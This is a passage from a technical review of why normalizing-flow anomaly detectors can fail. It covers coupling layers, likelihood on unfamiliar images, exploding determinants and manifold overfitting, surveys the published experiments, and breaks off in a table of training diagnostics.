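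The argument could also come from confusion over signs. Like the MSFlow paper, *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists by Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), defines the coupling layer from latent vector to data, as x2 = exp(s(z1)) * z2 + m(z1), where m is the shift. Under this definition, a very negative s means that the map from data to latent vector expands strongly, and the loss favours this when x1 predicts x2 well. But then the latent values don't tend to zero, so step 3 of the argument fails. Yu and colleagues, like the Glow paper, use s for the multiplier itself, so for them contraction means s near zero. In any case, Yao and colleagues write the layer from data to latent vector and add the log-determinant with a plus sign, which is the convention used here.

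The remaining possibility is that the loss in the code differs from the loss in the paper. If a program left out the log-determinant, the loss would be ½‖z‖², and contraction would be the best strategy. This would match much of what Yao and colleagues saw, since the loss would fall towards zero and every input would be mapped close to the Gaussian's point of highest density. This loss could never be negative, so a training curve that goes below zero would rule out the omission. Anomalib's code for both detectors includes the log-determinant, though it departs from the stated loss in two other ways.

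For CFLOW-AD, Anomalib divides the log-likelihood by the number of dimensions to get u, then minimises −log sigmoid(u), which equals log(1 + exp(−u)). This loss always falls as u rises, so it still penalises contraction. In the example, the contracting solution averages u = −3.67, which gives a loss of 3.70, while predict-and-expand averages u = −0.27, which gives 0.84. The loss also flattens as u rises, so raising the likelihood of inputs that already have a high one reduces it only slightly.

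When the feature extractor is a convolutional network such as ResNet, Anomalib's FastFlow passes the features through a normalisation layer before the flow. This layer multiplies each element by a trainable gain, and the log-determinant in the loss covers only the flow, so the layer can shrink the features without a penalty in the loss. If it multiplies an element by g < 1, the flow can expand the element by 1/g to restore its variance, which lowers the loss by log(1/g) nats. Halving every gain can therefore lower the loss by up to 0.69 nats per element without changing the latent vectors. This could continue until the clamps stop the flow from expanding the features further.

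This is the best support for the contraction idea, because the code does let the features shrink without a penalty in the loss. One would also expect such shrinking to make the loss keep falling without any improvement in detection. But the contraction happens before the flow, and the coupling layers respond with large positive values of s, the opposite of what Yao and colleagues predicted. The uncounted gain also adds the same constant to every input's log-likelihood, so on its own it wouldn't lower the AUROC. Anomalib's code is a reimplementation, and Yao and colleagues may have trained FastFlow with a different loss.

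### The near-identity solution and the "identical shortcut"

A coupling layer can also fail by leaving its input almost unchanged. Glow deliberately starts training near this solution by setting the last weights of each small network to zero. The solution is optimal if x2 already has variance 1 and x1 carries no information about it. Otherwise, moving away from it lowers the loss. In the example, the layer can gain up to 2.3 nats by learning to predict x2.

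If a whole flow stayed near the identity, its score would measure little more than the distance of the features from the origin. Such a score detects inputs with extreme values but misses those whose values are ordinary and only the relation between them is broken. In the example, the near-identity solution gives the normal point (1.5, 1.5) a log-likelihood of −4.09 and the anomaly (0, 1) a higher one, −2.34. Unlike the contracting solution, it doesn't map different inputs to similar latent vectors, because it barely moves them.

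Detectors that work by reconstruction, such as UniAD, have a similar-sounding problem. They treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly, but a flexible network may learn to copy its input, defects included. The UniAD paper calls this failure the "identical shortcut". Duarte and colleagues describe it for autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. If the compressed version has too many dimensions, the whole network can become the identity map for any input, familiar or not.

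In their supplement, Yao and colleagues distinguish homogeneous mapping from the identical shortcut. They attribute the shortcut to leakage, in which information about the defect reaches the output when the network should have removed it. UniAD counters this by masking, which prevents the network from seeing the neighbourhood of the feature it has to reproduce. In their account, homogeneous mapping is specific to flows and comes from sending several classes to a single latent centre, so it calls for a change to the base distribution. They also argue that a flow-based detector avoids the risk of leakage in principle, because it doesn't reconstruct anything.

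Copying the input is a problem for reconstruction networks but not in the same way for flows, and the loss explains this more clearly than leakage does. A flow is invertible, so its latent vector always keeps all the information about a defect, which is harmless. In a reconstruction network, copying gives an error of zero, the best possible training loss, so training can lead to it. A flow's loss doesn't favor the identity map in this way, because the resulting likelihood is the density of the raw features under N(0, I), which is usually far below what the flow could achieve.

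A single layer close to the identity can still contribute to the flow. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer flow on pictures of clothing and found that the first layer barely seemed to change the image, yet it passed on information that the second layer used to predict the part of its input that it had to transform.

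## How coupling layers assign high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs

The loss favours layers that predict one half of their input from the other and expand the prediction error. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, in flows trained on images, these predictions are about as accurate on unfamiliar images as on the training images. Such flows therefore give many unfamiliar images a high likelihood, sometimes higher than that of the training images. Kirichenko's team trained a Real NVP flow on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and used its likelihood to separate clothing from the handwritten digits of MNIST. The AUROC was 10.8%, so the flow usually gave digits a higher likelihood than clothing.

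### When a large scale raises the likelihood

Kirichenko and colleagues write the coupling layer as z2 = (x2 + t) * exp(s), so they shift before they scale. In the convention used here the scale comes first, and the shift t equals their t multiplied by exp(s). The scale s and the log-determinant are the same in both versions. Either way, the layer computes

z2 = (x2 − m(x1)) * exp(s(x1)),

where m(x1) is the network's prediction of x2. It equals −t in their convention and −t * exp(−s) in this one.

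The calculation for a single element gave −½ log v as the best scale s, where v is the variance of the prediction error x2 − m(x1). A large s therefore raises the likelihood only where t cancels x2 closely. At the best scale, the element adds s − ½ nats to the log-likelihood on average, apart from a constant, if no later layer changes it.

The network computes s from x1 alone, so training sets s according to how large the errors usually are for similar values of x1. Suppose a flow trained on photographs predicts a hidden pixel to within about 0.01 in smooth areas and 0.2 in textured ones. The best scales are then 4.6 and 1.6, and the average contributions are 4.1 and 1.1 nats, so a smooth image gains 3 nats over a textured one for every element the layer transforms. In a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, one layer transforms half of the 3,072 values, which makes the gain about 4,600 nats. This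 gain doesn't depend on what the smooth image shows or whether the flow trained on anything like it.

An input that breaks the learned relation still gets a low likelihood, as the anomaly (0, 1) did in the two-number example. The failure occurs on unfamiliar inputs whose halves predict each other in the way the flow has learned.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Image flows usually split the input into two halves with a checkerboard mask, which hides every other pixel. The network predicts each hidden pixel from the visible ones around it. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in nearly all images, so the network can make good predictions without information about the object in the picture.

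Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small flow with two coupling layers on FashionMNIST and plotted the values of s and t for each layer. The network easily predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits, although it had never trained on digits. The values of s were especially large in the background and in big patches of a single colour, where the best guess is the colour of the surrounding pixels. A larger flow trained on ImageNet behaved the same way on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset.

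Flows also use channel-wise masks. A "squeeze" step first rearranges the image into several smaller copies, each made of every second pixel in both directions, and the mask then hides some of the copies. The hidden pixels sit next to visible ones in the original image, so the network can again predict them from their neighbours.

The latent vectors also reflect an image's appearance more than its content. When Kirichenko and colleagues reshaped a digit's latent vector into an image, the digit's edges were recognisable. In another test, they took a flow trained on CelebA, replaced the latent values for a square in the middle of an image with random ones, and ran the flow backwards. The image outside the square was almost unchanged, and the flow filled the square with something like a face, even when the original was a house number or a CIFAR-10 photograph. So the latent vector retains information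 about where things are in the image, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a flow sends all inputs to nearly the same latent vector.

### Coupling-layer co-adaptation

Neighbouring pixels cannot be the whole explanation. In the three-layer flow mentioned earlier, Kirichenko and colleagues had replaced the checkerboard with horizontal masks, which hide the entire top or bottom half of the image. Most hidden pixels now had no visible neighbour. They then ran the flow on clothing and on digits:

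1. The first layer had to transform the bottom half using the top half. Its prediction was poor, and the layer barely seemed to change the image.
2. The second layer had to transform the top half using the bottom half. Its prediction was almost perfect, for clothing and digits alike.
3. The third layer transformed the bottom half again, and this time its prediction was almost perfect too.

A network trained only on clothing cannot predict the top of a digit from the bottom. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer stores information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer recovers it. The second layer stores information for the third in the same way. They call this coupling-layer co-adaptation.

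A made-up case shows how two affine layers can do this. Let the lower value b lie within about 0.001 of a multiple of 10 between 0 and 1,000, and let the upper value a lie between 1 and 2. The two values are unrelated, so no layer can predict one from the other directly. The first layer can set s = 0 and t = a, which changes b to b + a. The second layer can then compute the remainder of b + a divided by 10, which equals a to within about 0.001. It subtracts this remainder from a and multiplies the difference by 1,000, which adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the log-determinant.

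If the network has learned this rule exactly, it works equally well for a = 5, which never occurs in training. The flow would give that input almost the same likelihood, since moving b by 5 makes little difference on a range of 1,000. The gain is possible because b is regular, which leaves room to store another number without confusion. In real images, large patches of one colour could leave the same kind of room for a faint pattern, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such patches make the information easier to encode and decode. They showed co-adaptation only with horizontal masks, and hypothesise that it also occurs with checkerboard and channel-wise masks.

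### Blocking the two mechanisms

If these mechanisms cause the failure, blocking them should improve detection, and one way to do that is to change the mask. The cycle mask divides the image into four quadrants, and each layer transforms one quadrant using only the one before it. Information about a quadrant has to pass through the other three before a layer can use it to transform that quadrant again. This hides most neighbouring pixels and makes co-adaptation harder. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the three masks in flows of the same size, each with eight coupling layers.

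Another way is to make the network inside the coupling layer less able to copy detail by inserting a bottleneck, a pair of layers that compresses the signal to a few numbers and expands it again. The table shows the results of both changes for flows trained on clothing (FashionMNIST) and on faces (CelebA). The unfamiliar images are digits for the clothing flows and house numbers (SVHN) for the face flows.

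| Change | Clothing against digits | Faces against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | Digits more likely | House numbers more likely |
| Horizontal mask | Digits more likely on average, but ranking improved | House numbers more likely on average, but ranking improved |
| Cycle mask | Clothing more likely on average | House numbers slightly more likely |
| Bottleneck (10, 50 or 100 numbers for clothing; 30, 80 or 150 for faces) | Clothing more likely, with the clearest gap at 10 and 50 | House numbers slightly more likely, but ranking improved |

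As the bottleneck for the clothing flow narrowed, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothing stayed the same. The extra capacity had mainly helped the flow fit digits, which it was not trained on. With a bottleneck of 10, the network could no longer predict the hidden pixels of a digit, and in the middle layers its values of s and t for a digit resembled those for clothing. These results support both mechanisms, but Kirichenko and colleagues report them as histograms without AUROCs, and neither change solved the problem for faces.

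Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, made a similar change and measured its effect on AUROC. They trained two versions of Glow on FashionMNIST. The usual version computes s and t with convolutions, which favour local patterns, and its AUROC for separating clothing from digits was 15%. A version with fully connected layers, which have no such preference, reached 81%. The fully connected version was the better detector even though it was a much worse model of clothing, needing 4.8 bits per pixel value against 2.9 for the convolutional one.

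### Capacity is not the limit

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that flows can represent the difference between datasets they otherwise fail to separate. They trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. The objective stops pushing down an unwanted image's likelihood once it falls below a threshold, so that training doesn't drive it towards minus infinity. The flows clearly separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA, CIFAR-10 from SVHN, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset in the pair they were trained to favour.

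The training didn't teach the flows to recognise unfamiliar images in general. A flow that had learned to assign low likelihood to CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and a flow trained against SVHN still gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. So a flow can tell datasets apart, but ordinary training on one dataset does little to make it do so. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others. They also prove that a density can match another on every training image and still be high on any other chosen set of images.

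### What later work confirmed and disputed

Schirrmeister and colleagues reached a similar view to Kirichenko and colleagues in a study published the same month. They trained Glow separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images. All four flows ranked images by likelihood in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96. Small flows that processed only 8 × 8 pixel patches gave rankings that correlated above 0.95 with those of the full flows. Most of the likelihood therefore comes from local structure that these datasets share, whichever one the flow was trained on.

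They also combined pairs of images, taking the Fourier amplitudes from one and the phases from the other. Amplitudes record how strong the coarse and fine patterns are, and phases largely determine the visible shapes, so people would recognise the image that supplied the phases. The flow's likelihood followed the image that supplied the amplitudes, with a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.05 for the other image.

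Other image models also rely on local structure. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) compares autoregressive models, which predict each pixel from earlier ones, and restricts some of them to nearby pixels. Letting the models use pixels from a wider area helped them on new images from the training dataset but hurt them on other datasets. The paper concludes that image datasets share local features but not non-local ones.

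Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, argue that the architecture of flows cannot be the only cause, since PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, also assigns high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs. They tested five kinds of flow, including residual flows, which have no coupling layers, and a version of Glow whose log-determinant is the same for every input. In all five, simpler images had latent vectors closer to the origin. They conclude that low image complexity, which they measure by how well an image compresses, raises the likelihood through both the latent density and the log-determinant.

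The result for the constant-determinant Glow rules out one part of the mechanism, because an unfamiliar image cannot gain likelihood from a larger s when the log-determinant is fixed. It can still gain likelihood from accurate prediction, because a small prediction error gives a small z2 and a higher Gaussian density. Smooth images are easy to both predict and compress, so the explanations based on prediction and compressibility overlap more than the dispute suggests. The evidence from residual flows and PixelCNN is a stronger objection to any account that depends on masks and coupling layers. Kirichenko and colleagues studied only coupling-layer flows in detail and hypothesized that their explanation extends to other flows.

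In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) treat the preference for local correlations as half of an explanation, the half that covers why a flow assigns high density to some unfamiliar images. Their own work addresses why a flow never generates such images when sampled, and they find similar failures in diffusion models.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, ran an experiment that fits the prediction account, although they interpret it through entropy. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and added faint random noise to SVHN images. Detection was very poor without noise, but the AUROC approached 100% once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. The flow cannot predict independent noise on a hidden pixel from its neighbours, and it multiplies that noise by exp(s), so the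 noise lowers the likelihood most in the smooth areas where s is largest.

### Flows on features instead of pixels

If a flow fails because it learns local pixel correlations, it should do better on inputs that describe an image's content. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet that turns each image into an embedding, a vector of 1,792 numbers. They trained a Real NVP flow with eight coupling layers on the embeddings of one of three datasets and used the other two as unfamiliar data. The table compares the AUROCs, in percent, of Real NVP flows trained on embeddings and on pixels.

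| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Pixels | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 99.99 |
| CelebA (faces) | SVHN | 6.3 | 99.99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | CelebA | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | CelebA | 56.0 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | SVHN | 6.0 | 73.3 |

Embeddings help in every row. Lower dimension alone can't explain this, since an embedding has more than half as many numbers as the 3,072 in an image. The result is weak for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the two likelihood distributions overlap heavily. Faces and house numbers are each a narrow subject, while CIFAR-10 mixes animals and vehicles, so variety in the training data may make the task harder, though one pair of datasets is too little to establish that.

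Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, called this analysis very limited and extended it. They trained flows for a single epoch on the features of a ResNet-18 that had learned to classify CIFAR-10. Against SVHN, the AUROC was 85.6% with the raw feature vectors and 96.5% after they scaled every vector to length 1. Against CIFAR-100, which looks much more like CIFAR-10, scaling raised the AUROC from 57.7% to 85.9%. Their explanation is that the length of a feature vector reflects how confident the classifier is. An ordinary picture of a cat can produce an unusually long vector, and a flow trained on raw features may give it a low likelihood for that reason alone.

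The feature extractor also matters. Cook and colleagues trained a flow on the features of each of 80 classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. Flows separated ImageNet from a set of texture photographs better when the extractor clustered each class more tightly. The correlation between tightness and AUROC was 0.72. The kind of flow mattered less. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Real NVP scored 92.1%, Glow 97.0% and a residual flow 96.9%.

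### Could correlated channels play the part of neighbouring pixels?

Industrial detectors already run their flows on pretrained features. Gudovskiy and colleagues explain the move to these features by citing the finding that generative models of images capture low-level correlations. Abu Zaid and colleagues state that training on deep features resolves the problem. If that were entirely true, the mechanisms in this section could not explain why these detectors fail when trained on many classes.

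However, the embeddings in these experiments come from the end of the classifier and summarise the whole image, whereas industrial detectors use features from intermediate layers, which describe edges, textures and parts. The task also differs, because a defect is a small change in a familiar object, while a house number is unrelated to a face.

In a feature map, correlated channels probably play the role that neighbouring pixels play in an image. A channel is one of the several hundred numbers that the extractor computes at each location. In every coupling layer of FastFlow, Yu and colleagues split the channels into two halves and compute s and t with convolutions that alternate between 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 kernels. The 1 × 1 convolutions predict the hidden channels from the visible ones at the same location. The 3 × 3 convolutions can also use the visible channels at adjacent locations, whose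 features come from overlapping parts of the image. CFLOW-AD treats each location separately, so the only features its network can use are the visible channels at that location.

All the channels come from the same frozen extractor and often respond to the same edge or texture, so they probably carry overlapping information. Some of that overlap should hold for any image, including a defective one. DifferNet is the clearest example because its 768 numbers are the same 256 channels measured at three image sizes, and a defect that changes a channel at one size will probably change it similarly at the others. A flow that predicts a channel's value at one size from its value at another, and expands the small prediction error, would then assign high likelihood to both normal and defective images.

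This transfer from pixels to channels is a conjecture, because none of the studies discussed here has measured how well a flow predicts the hidden channels of defective features. Single-class detectors such as DifferNet are highly accurate, so these generic relations don't usually prevent a flow from detecting defects. The conjecture can explain the failure on many classes only if a shared flow depends more on these relations than a flow trained on one product does. This is plausible, because relations that hold for all 15 products improve the fit on every training image, but it has not been tested.

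Abu Zaid and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on the role of s. They replaced the affine coupling layers in three industrial detectors with additive ones, which have a shift but no scale, and added linear layers that expand every input by the same factor. An unfamiliar input can't gain likelihood from a large s in such a flow. The table shows the mean image-level AUROC in percent over three runs, with one model per category.

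| Detector | MVTec AD, affine | MVTec AD, additive | VisA, affine | VisA, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 91.3 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| U-Flow | 92.7 | 94.5 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| CFLOW-AD | 72.5 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 88.4 |

The additive versions did about as well or better, and their results varied less from run to run. An input-dependent scale therefore seems to add little to detection on a single product. CFLOW-AD's large gain may come more from stable training than from better likelihoods, since its affine version's results varied so widely between runs. The additive flows can still predict hidden channels through t, so the experiment removes only one of the ways good prediction raises the likelihood. Running the same comparison with one model for all categories would show whether the scale does more harm there. A more direct check would repeat the plots of Kirichenko and colleagues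 on feature maps and compare the prediction errors for hidden channels in normal and defective regions.

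## Why the training loss can fall while detection gets worse

When a coupling layer predicts some channels almost perfectly, it can raise the likelihood without limit by expanding the remaining error. A flow can therefore keep lowering its loss throughout training along any direction in which the normal features barely vary, whether or not that direction helps to detect defects. The log-determinant keeps growing and comes to dominate the likelihood, a problem called an exploding determinant. This would explain the run in which Yao and colleagues saw FastFlow's loss and AUROC fall together. For multi-class models it remains a hypothesis, because none of the studies discussed here tracked the log-determinant of such a model during training.

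### The gain from a direction that hardly varies

Suppose a layer predicts one element with an error of variance v and uses the best scale, s = −½ log v. If no later layer changes the element, its average log-likelihood, with the constant included, is

−½ log 2π − ½ − ½ log v = −½ log(2πev).

| Variance v | Best s | Average log-likelihood of the element |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.42 |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.88 |
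| 0.0001 | 4.61 | 3.19 |

Each hundredfold fall in v adds 2.3 nats per element, and the likelihood grows without limit as v approaches zero. If a flow improves its predictions of 100 elements from v = 0.01 to v = 0.0001, its log-likelihood rises by 230 nats.

These directions can dominate late in training. The derivative of the loss with respect to s, v exp(2s) − 1, is close to −1 for any element whose latent variance is still far below 1, however small v is. Once the flow has fitted the ordinary directions, most of the remaining gradient on the scales therefore comes from the nearly constant ones.

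Hong, Park and Chun (2022), in *On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, derived the same result for a flow with one affine coupling layer, which computes its scale and shift from a second input. The loss has no lower bound if the scale tends to infinity while the shift cancels the data. This requires the second input to determine the data exactly, just as x1 would have to determine x2 in an ordinary coupling layer. *Jacobian Determinant of Normalizing Flows* (2021) describes how, in whole flows without constraints, the determinant and the variance of the hidden layers grow throughout training until the gradients explode or vanish.

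### Why feature vectors have such directions

Some channels of a frozen extractor are probably inactive on industrial images. A channel that responds to fur or faces may output almost the same value for every photograph of a screw. Other channels are redundant, so a flow can compute one from the rest with little error.

Small datasets add to the problem. DifferNet describes each image with 768 numbers, and an MVTec AD category has at most 391 training images. Any 391 points lie in a flat subspace of at most 390 dimensions, which leaves at least 378 directions with no variation. Transformed copies of the images add some variation. Pooling all 15 categories removes this cause, and detectors that model each location separately have many more vectors to learn from.

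Even with unlimited data, features may lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension than the feature space. An undamaged bottle's appearance depends on a few things, such as its position and the lighting, but its feature vector has hundreds of elements. The manifold hypothesis is the idea that natural data lie near such surfaces.

### Manifold overfitting

*Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2022) proves that a model trained by maximum likelihood can find the surface where the data lie and still learn the wrong distribution on it. In the paper's simplest example, the data take only two values, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model places a narrow Gaussian at each point and must learn their weights. As the Gaussians narrow, the likelihood tends to infinity for any positive weights, including wrong ones.

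The wrong weights, 0.8 and 0.2, raise the loss by 0.58 nats per example compared with the right ones, but halving the width of both Gaussians lowers it by 0.69. A model with the wrong weights and narrower peaks therefore has a lower loss than one with the right weights and wider peaks. The general theorem covers any smooth distribution on a lower-dimensional surface. A sequence of models can converge to that distribution while their density tends to infinity on the surface and to zero away from it, even if the data follow a different distribution on the surface.

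The argument against collapse to a point equated a higher likelihood with latent vectors closer to the base distribution. That guarantee fails here because it requires the data to have a density in the full space. Data lying exactly on a surface have no such density, so the KL divergence stays infinite even as the loss keeps improving.

Held-out normal data lie on the same surface as the training data and also get high likelihoods, so testing on them doesn't reveal the failure. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues contrast this with ordinary overfitting, where the model memorises training examples and gives new ones a low likelihood.

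The image experiments support the theory, but none of them used a flow trained directly on pixels. On SVHN, a variational autoencoder (a model that compresses images and rebuilds them probabilistically) had an FID of 311.5. FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones, and lower is better. Reducing each image to 20 numbers and fitting a flow to those numbers lowered the FID to 52.9.

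A model can assign high density to data that it would rarely generate. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, one spread out in two directions and the other in only one. If the thinner Gaussian receives a thousandth of the probability, and its standard deviation in the two thin directions is a ten-thousandth of that in the long one, the density at its centre is about ten times that at the centre of the other. The model would still generate a point from the thinner Gaussian only once in a thousand samples.

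### How the score loses sight of defects

The effect on detection depends on how far defects move features along the nearly constant directions. If the flow has learned a scale of 100 for one such direction, a defect that moves a feature by 0.05 along it produces a latent value of 5 and lowers the log-likelihood by 12.5 nats. Exploding determinants can therefore make a detector more sensitive to anything that leaves the surface, which may be part of why single-class flows work so well.

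A defect that leaves these directions unchanged gets no such penalty. On a scratched screw, for example, an inactive channel can stay inactive and redundant channels can still match each other. These directions then add large numbers to the score but no information about defects.

Suppose, for example, that defects lower the informative part of the log-likelihood by 10 nats on average, and that this part has a standard deviation of 5 nats among both normal and defective images. If both distributions are Gaussian, the AUROC is 92%. Now add 100 elements that the flow has scaled to variance 1 and that defects do not affect. Their squared norm adds independent variation to the log-likelihood with a standard deviation of 7 nats, and the AUROC falls to 79%.

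The log-determinant can add much more, because s is larger for inputs whose channels are easier to predict. If the average s over the 100 elements has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images, their sum has a standard deviation of 20 nats and the AUROC falls to 63%. At 0.5, the AUROC falls to 56%. In a flow initialised like Glow, s starts near zero, so this variation can develop only during training. Meanwhile, the same elements add hundreds of nats to the average likelihood, so the loss and the AUROC fall together.

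The example assumes that the variation in s is unrelated to defects. If defective regions were easier to predict, for instance because a missing part exposed a plain background, the AUROC could fall below 50%.

This account does not yet explain why shared training should be worse, since models of a single product have nearly constant directions too, and probably more of them. One possible reason is that a shared model gets more training per epoch. An epoch on all of MVTec AD contains about 9 to 60 times as many images as an epoch on one category, so the same process may go further in a shared model.

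### Numerical failure

Very large scales also amplify rounding error. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers carry about seven significant digits, so if the layers multiply a prediction error by ten million for a feature with a value near 1, the latent value is mostly rounding error.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) studied a related failure in which the flow contracts some direction so strongly that it can no longer recover the input. They ran images forwards and backwards through a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the reconstruction error. The error was infinite for every image of random noise, for 39% of images from tinyImageNet and for 37% of texture photographs. On these inputs the change-of-variables formula no longer holds, so the likelihood means little. These failures were not immediately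 apparent during training.

This does not explain every misranking. The same model reconstructed SVHN's house-number images as accurately as its own training images, yet flows trained on CIFAR-10 give the SVHN images high likelihoods. Behrmann and colleagues also point out that the training loss discourages strong contraction around the training data but not elsewhere.

### Flows with a constant determinant

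One remedy is a uniformly scaling flow, such as one built from additive coupling layers, whose Jacobian log-determinant is the same for every input. With a standard Gaussian base, its likelihood ranking then depends only on the latent norm.

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested flows on artificial data from two Gaussians, and affine flows did badly in 128 dimensions. One Gaussian is centred at (1, …, 1) and has variance 1 in every coordinate. The other is centred at (−1, …, −1) and has variance 5 in half of the coordinates and ½ in the rest. In 128 dimensions, the log-densities at the two centres differ by about 29 nats, so training favours different determinants for the two clusters in an affine flow. For each kind of flow and each dimension, they tried ten settings and kept the one with the best validation loss. The latent norm of the uniformly scaling flow tracked the true density even in 128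 dimensions, where two affine runs failed outright. They traced such failures to locally exploding determinants.

Replacing affine layers with additive and linear ones in the three industrial detectors also made the results vary less between runs. The table adds pixel-level AUROCs to the MVTec AD averages given earlier, all in percent. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, calculated for each category and then averaged.

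| Detector | Image level, affine | Image level, uniformly scaling | Pixel level, affine | Pixel level, uniformly scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFLOW-AD | 72.5 ± 12.8 | 90.8 ± 1.1 | 95.4 ± 1.0 | 96.6 ± 0.0 |
| U-Flow | 92.7 ± 4.6 | 94.5 ± 0.6 | 95.9 ± 2.8 | 97.0 ± 0.4 |
| FastFlow | 91.3 ± 1.5 | 91.0 ± 0.9 | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 96.8 ± 0.2 |

The averages combine large gains on some classes with large losses on others. CFLOW-AD improved from 32.6% to 99.3% on metal nuts and from 35.3% to 96.9% on toothbrushes. FastFlow improved from 67.7% to 83.9% on screws but fell from 91.8% to 71.0% on cables. With additive coupling but no added linear layers, FastFlow's image-level average fell 7.1 points, while CFLOW-AD and U-Flow kept their gains.

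As described in its paper, CFLOW-AD is the only one of the three that includes the log-determinant in its score, so its large gain fits the idea that a varying determinant disturbs the ranking. But Zhang and colleagues obtained 91.6% from one affine CFLOW-AD trained on all 15 categories, so the 72.5% for separate models probably reflects the training setup more than affine coupling itself.

Abu Zaid and colleagues trained only single-category models, with default settings and three runs each. They also stopped training after three epochs without improvement, which could have hidden the kind of late decline that Yao and colleagues saw. The single-category results show that detectors can work without a varying determinant, but not that a varying determinant causes the multi-class failure.

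Earlier work also supports this. *OneFlow* (Maziarka, Śmieja and colleagues, 2020) trained flows to enclose 95% of the normal data in the smallest possible volume. On a thyroid dataset, the constant-determinant version had the best F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of all the methods compared, and the variable-determinant version came third. On a network-intrusion dataset, the two versions performed almost equally.

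Flows with a constant determinant are less flexible. In *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) proved that they cannot approximate every distribution, however large the network. The density of such a flow has as many peaks as its base distribution, so with a single Gaussian it has one. If the data form two clusters, a bridge of high density remains between them, and an anomaly there could look normal. This matters more for a model trained on 15 products than for a model trained on one.

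### Practical guards and their costs

Clamping s bounds the loss, but the usual limits still let it fall a long way. With a limit of 1.9 and six layers acting on each element, the clamp keeps the flow from reaching the best scale only when v is below about 10^−10. Hong and colleagues cap the multiplier at 1, so a layer can never expand its input. This removes the unbounded gain, but a coupling layer can then no longer scale small prediction errors up to unit variance. Abu Zaid and colleagues adjusted the clamp for their unstable affine flows but could not eliminate the failures.

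Adding noise to the training features limits the gain. If the noise is independent across elements with a standard deviation of 0.1, no flow can average more than 0.88 nats per element on the noisy data. The noise also hides small defects. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.05 lowered the log-likelihood by 12.5 nats at a scale of 100, but the same shift lowers it by only about 0.1 at a scale of 10. Less noise hides less but produces a sharply peaked density that is hard to learn. In Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues' experiments on SVHN, noise barely changed a variational autoencoder's FID and lowered an autoregressive model's from 168.3 to 149.2. Reducing the dimension first lowered the autoregressive model's FID to 60.1. *Multi-Flow* (2025), an industrial detector for products photographed from several sides, uses noise differently, giving it to the flow as an extra input.

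Reducing the dimension before fitting the flow removes the nearly constant directions. But the flow can't detect a defect that shows up only in the discarded directions, so a detector needs a separate check on how well the reduced features reproduce the originals. It is also safer to learn the reduction before the flow. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) explains that training a reduction by likelihood alone can produce a degenerate surface because of the log-determinant.

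Early stopping adds no computation, but it requires a way to tell when to stop. The likelihood of held-out normal images is unreliable for this because it may keep rising while detection gets worse. The AUROC can show when to stop, but computing it requires labelled defects, which are scarce in practice. Choosing the epoch by the AUROC on the test images makes the published result better than the detector would achieve in use.

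A prior on the determinant penalises extreme values during training. Abu Zaid and colleagues use a log-normal prior, which treats the log-determinant as a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and a chosen variance σ². For an image with c channels, their printed formula gives a variance of σ²/c, so the penalty is stronger than stated. The method suits flows whose determinant depends only on the weights. It needs a sensible σ, because a tight prior will prevent a good fit if the features require a log-determinant of several hundred.

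Behrmann and colleagues instead penalise strong stretching in both the forward and the inverse map. In image classifiers with affine coupling, this restored accurate inversion and left classification accuracy about the same (89.5% against 89.1%), while training took 1.26 times as much computation. They did not test the penalty on anomaly detection.

### What to log during training

The most useful step is to record the two terms of the loss, the squared norm and the log-determinant, separately on both training images and held-out normal images. If the flow is contracting its input, as Yao and colleagues propose, both terms will fall. If the determinant is exploding, the log-determinant will rise while the squared norm stays roughly constant.

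| Quantity | Healthy run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ½‖z‖² per dimension | Settles near ½ | Stays near ½ while the loss keeps falling |
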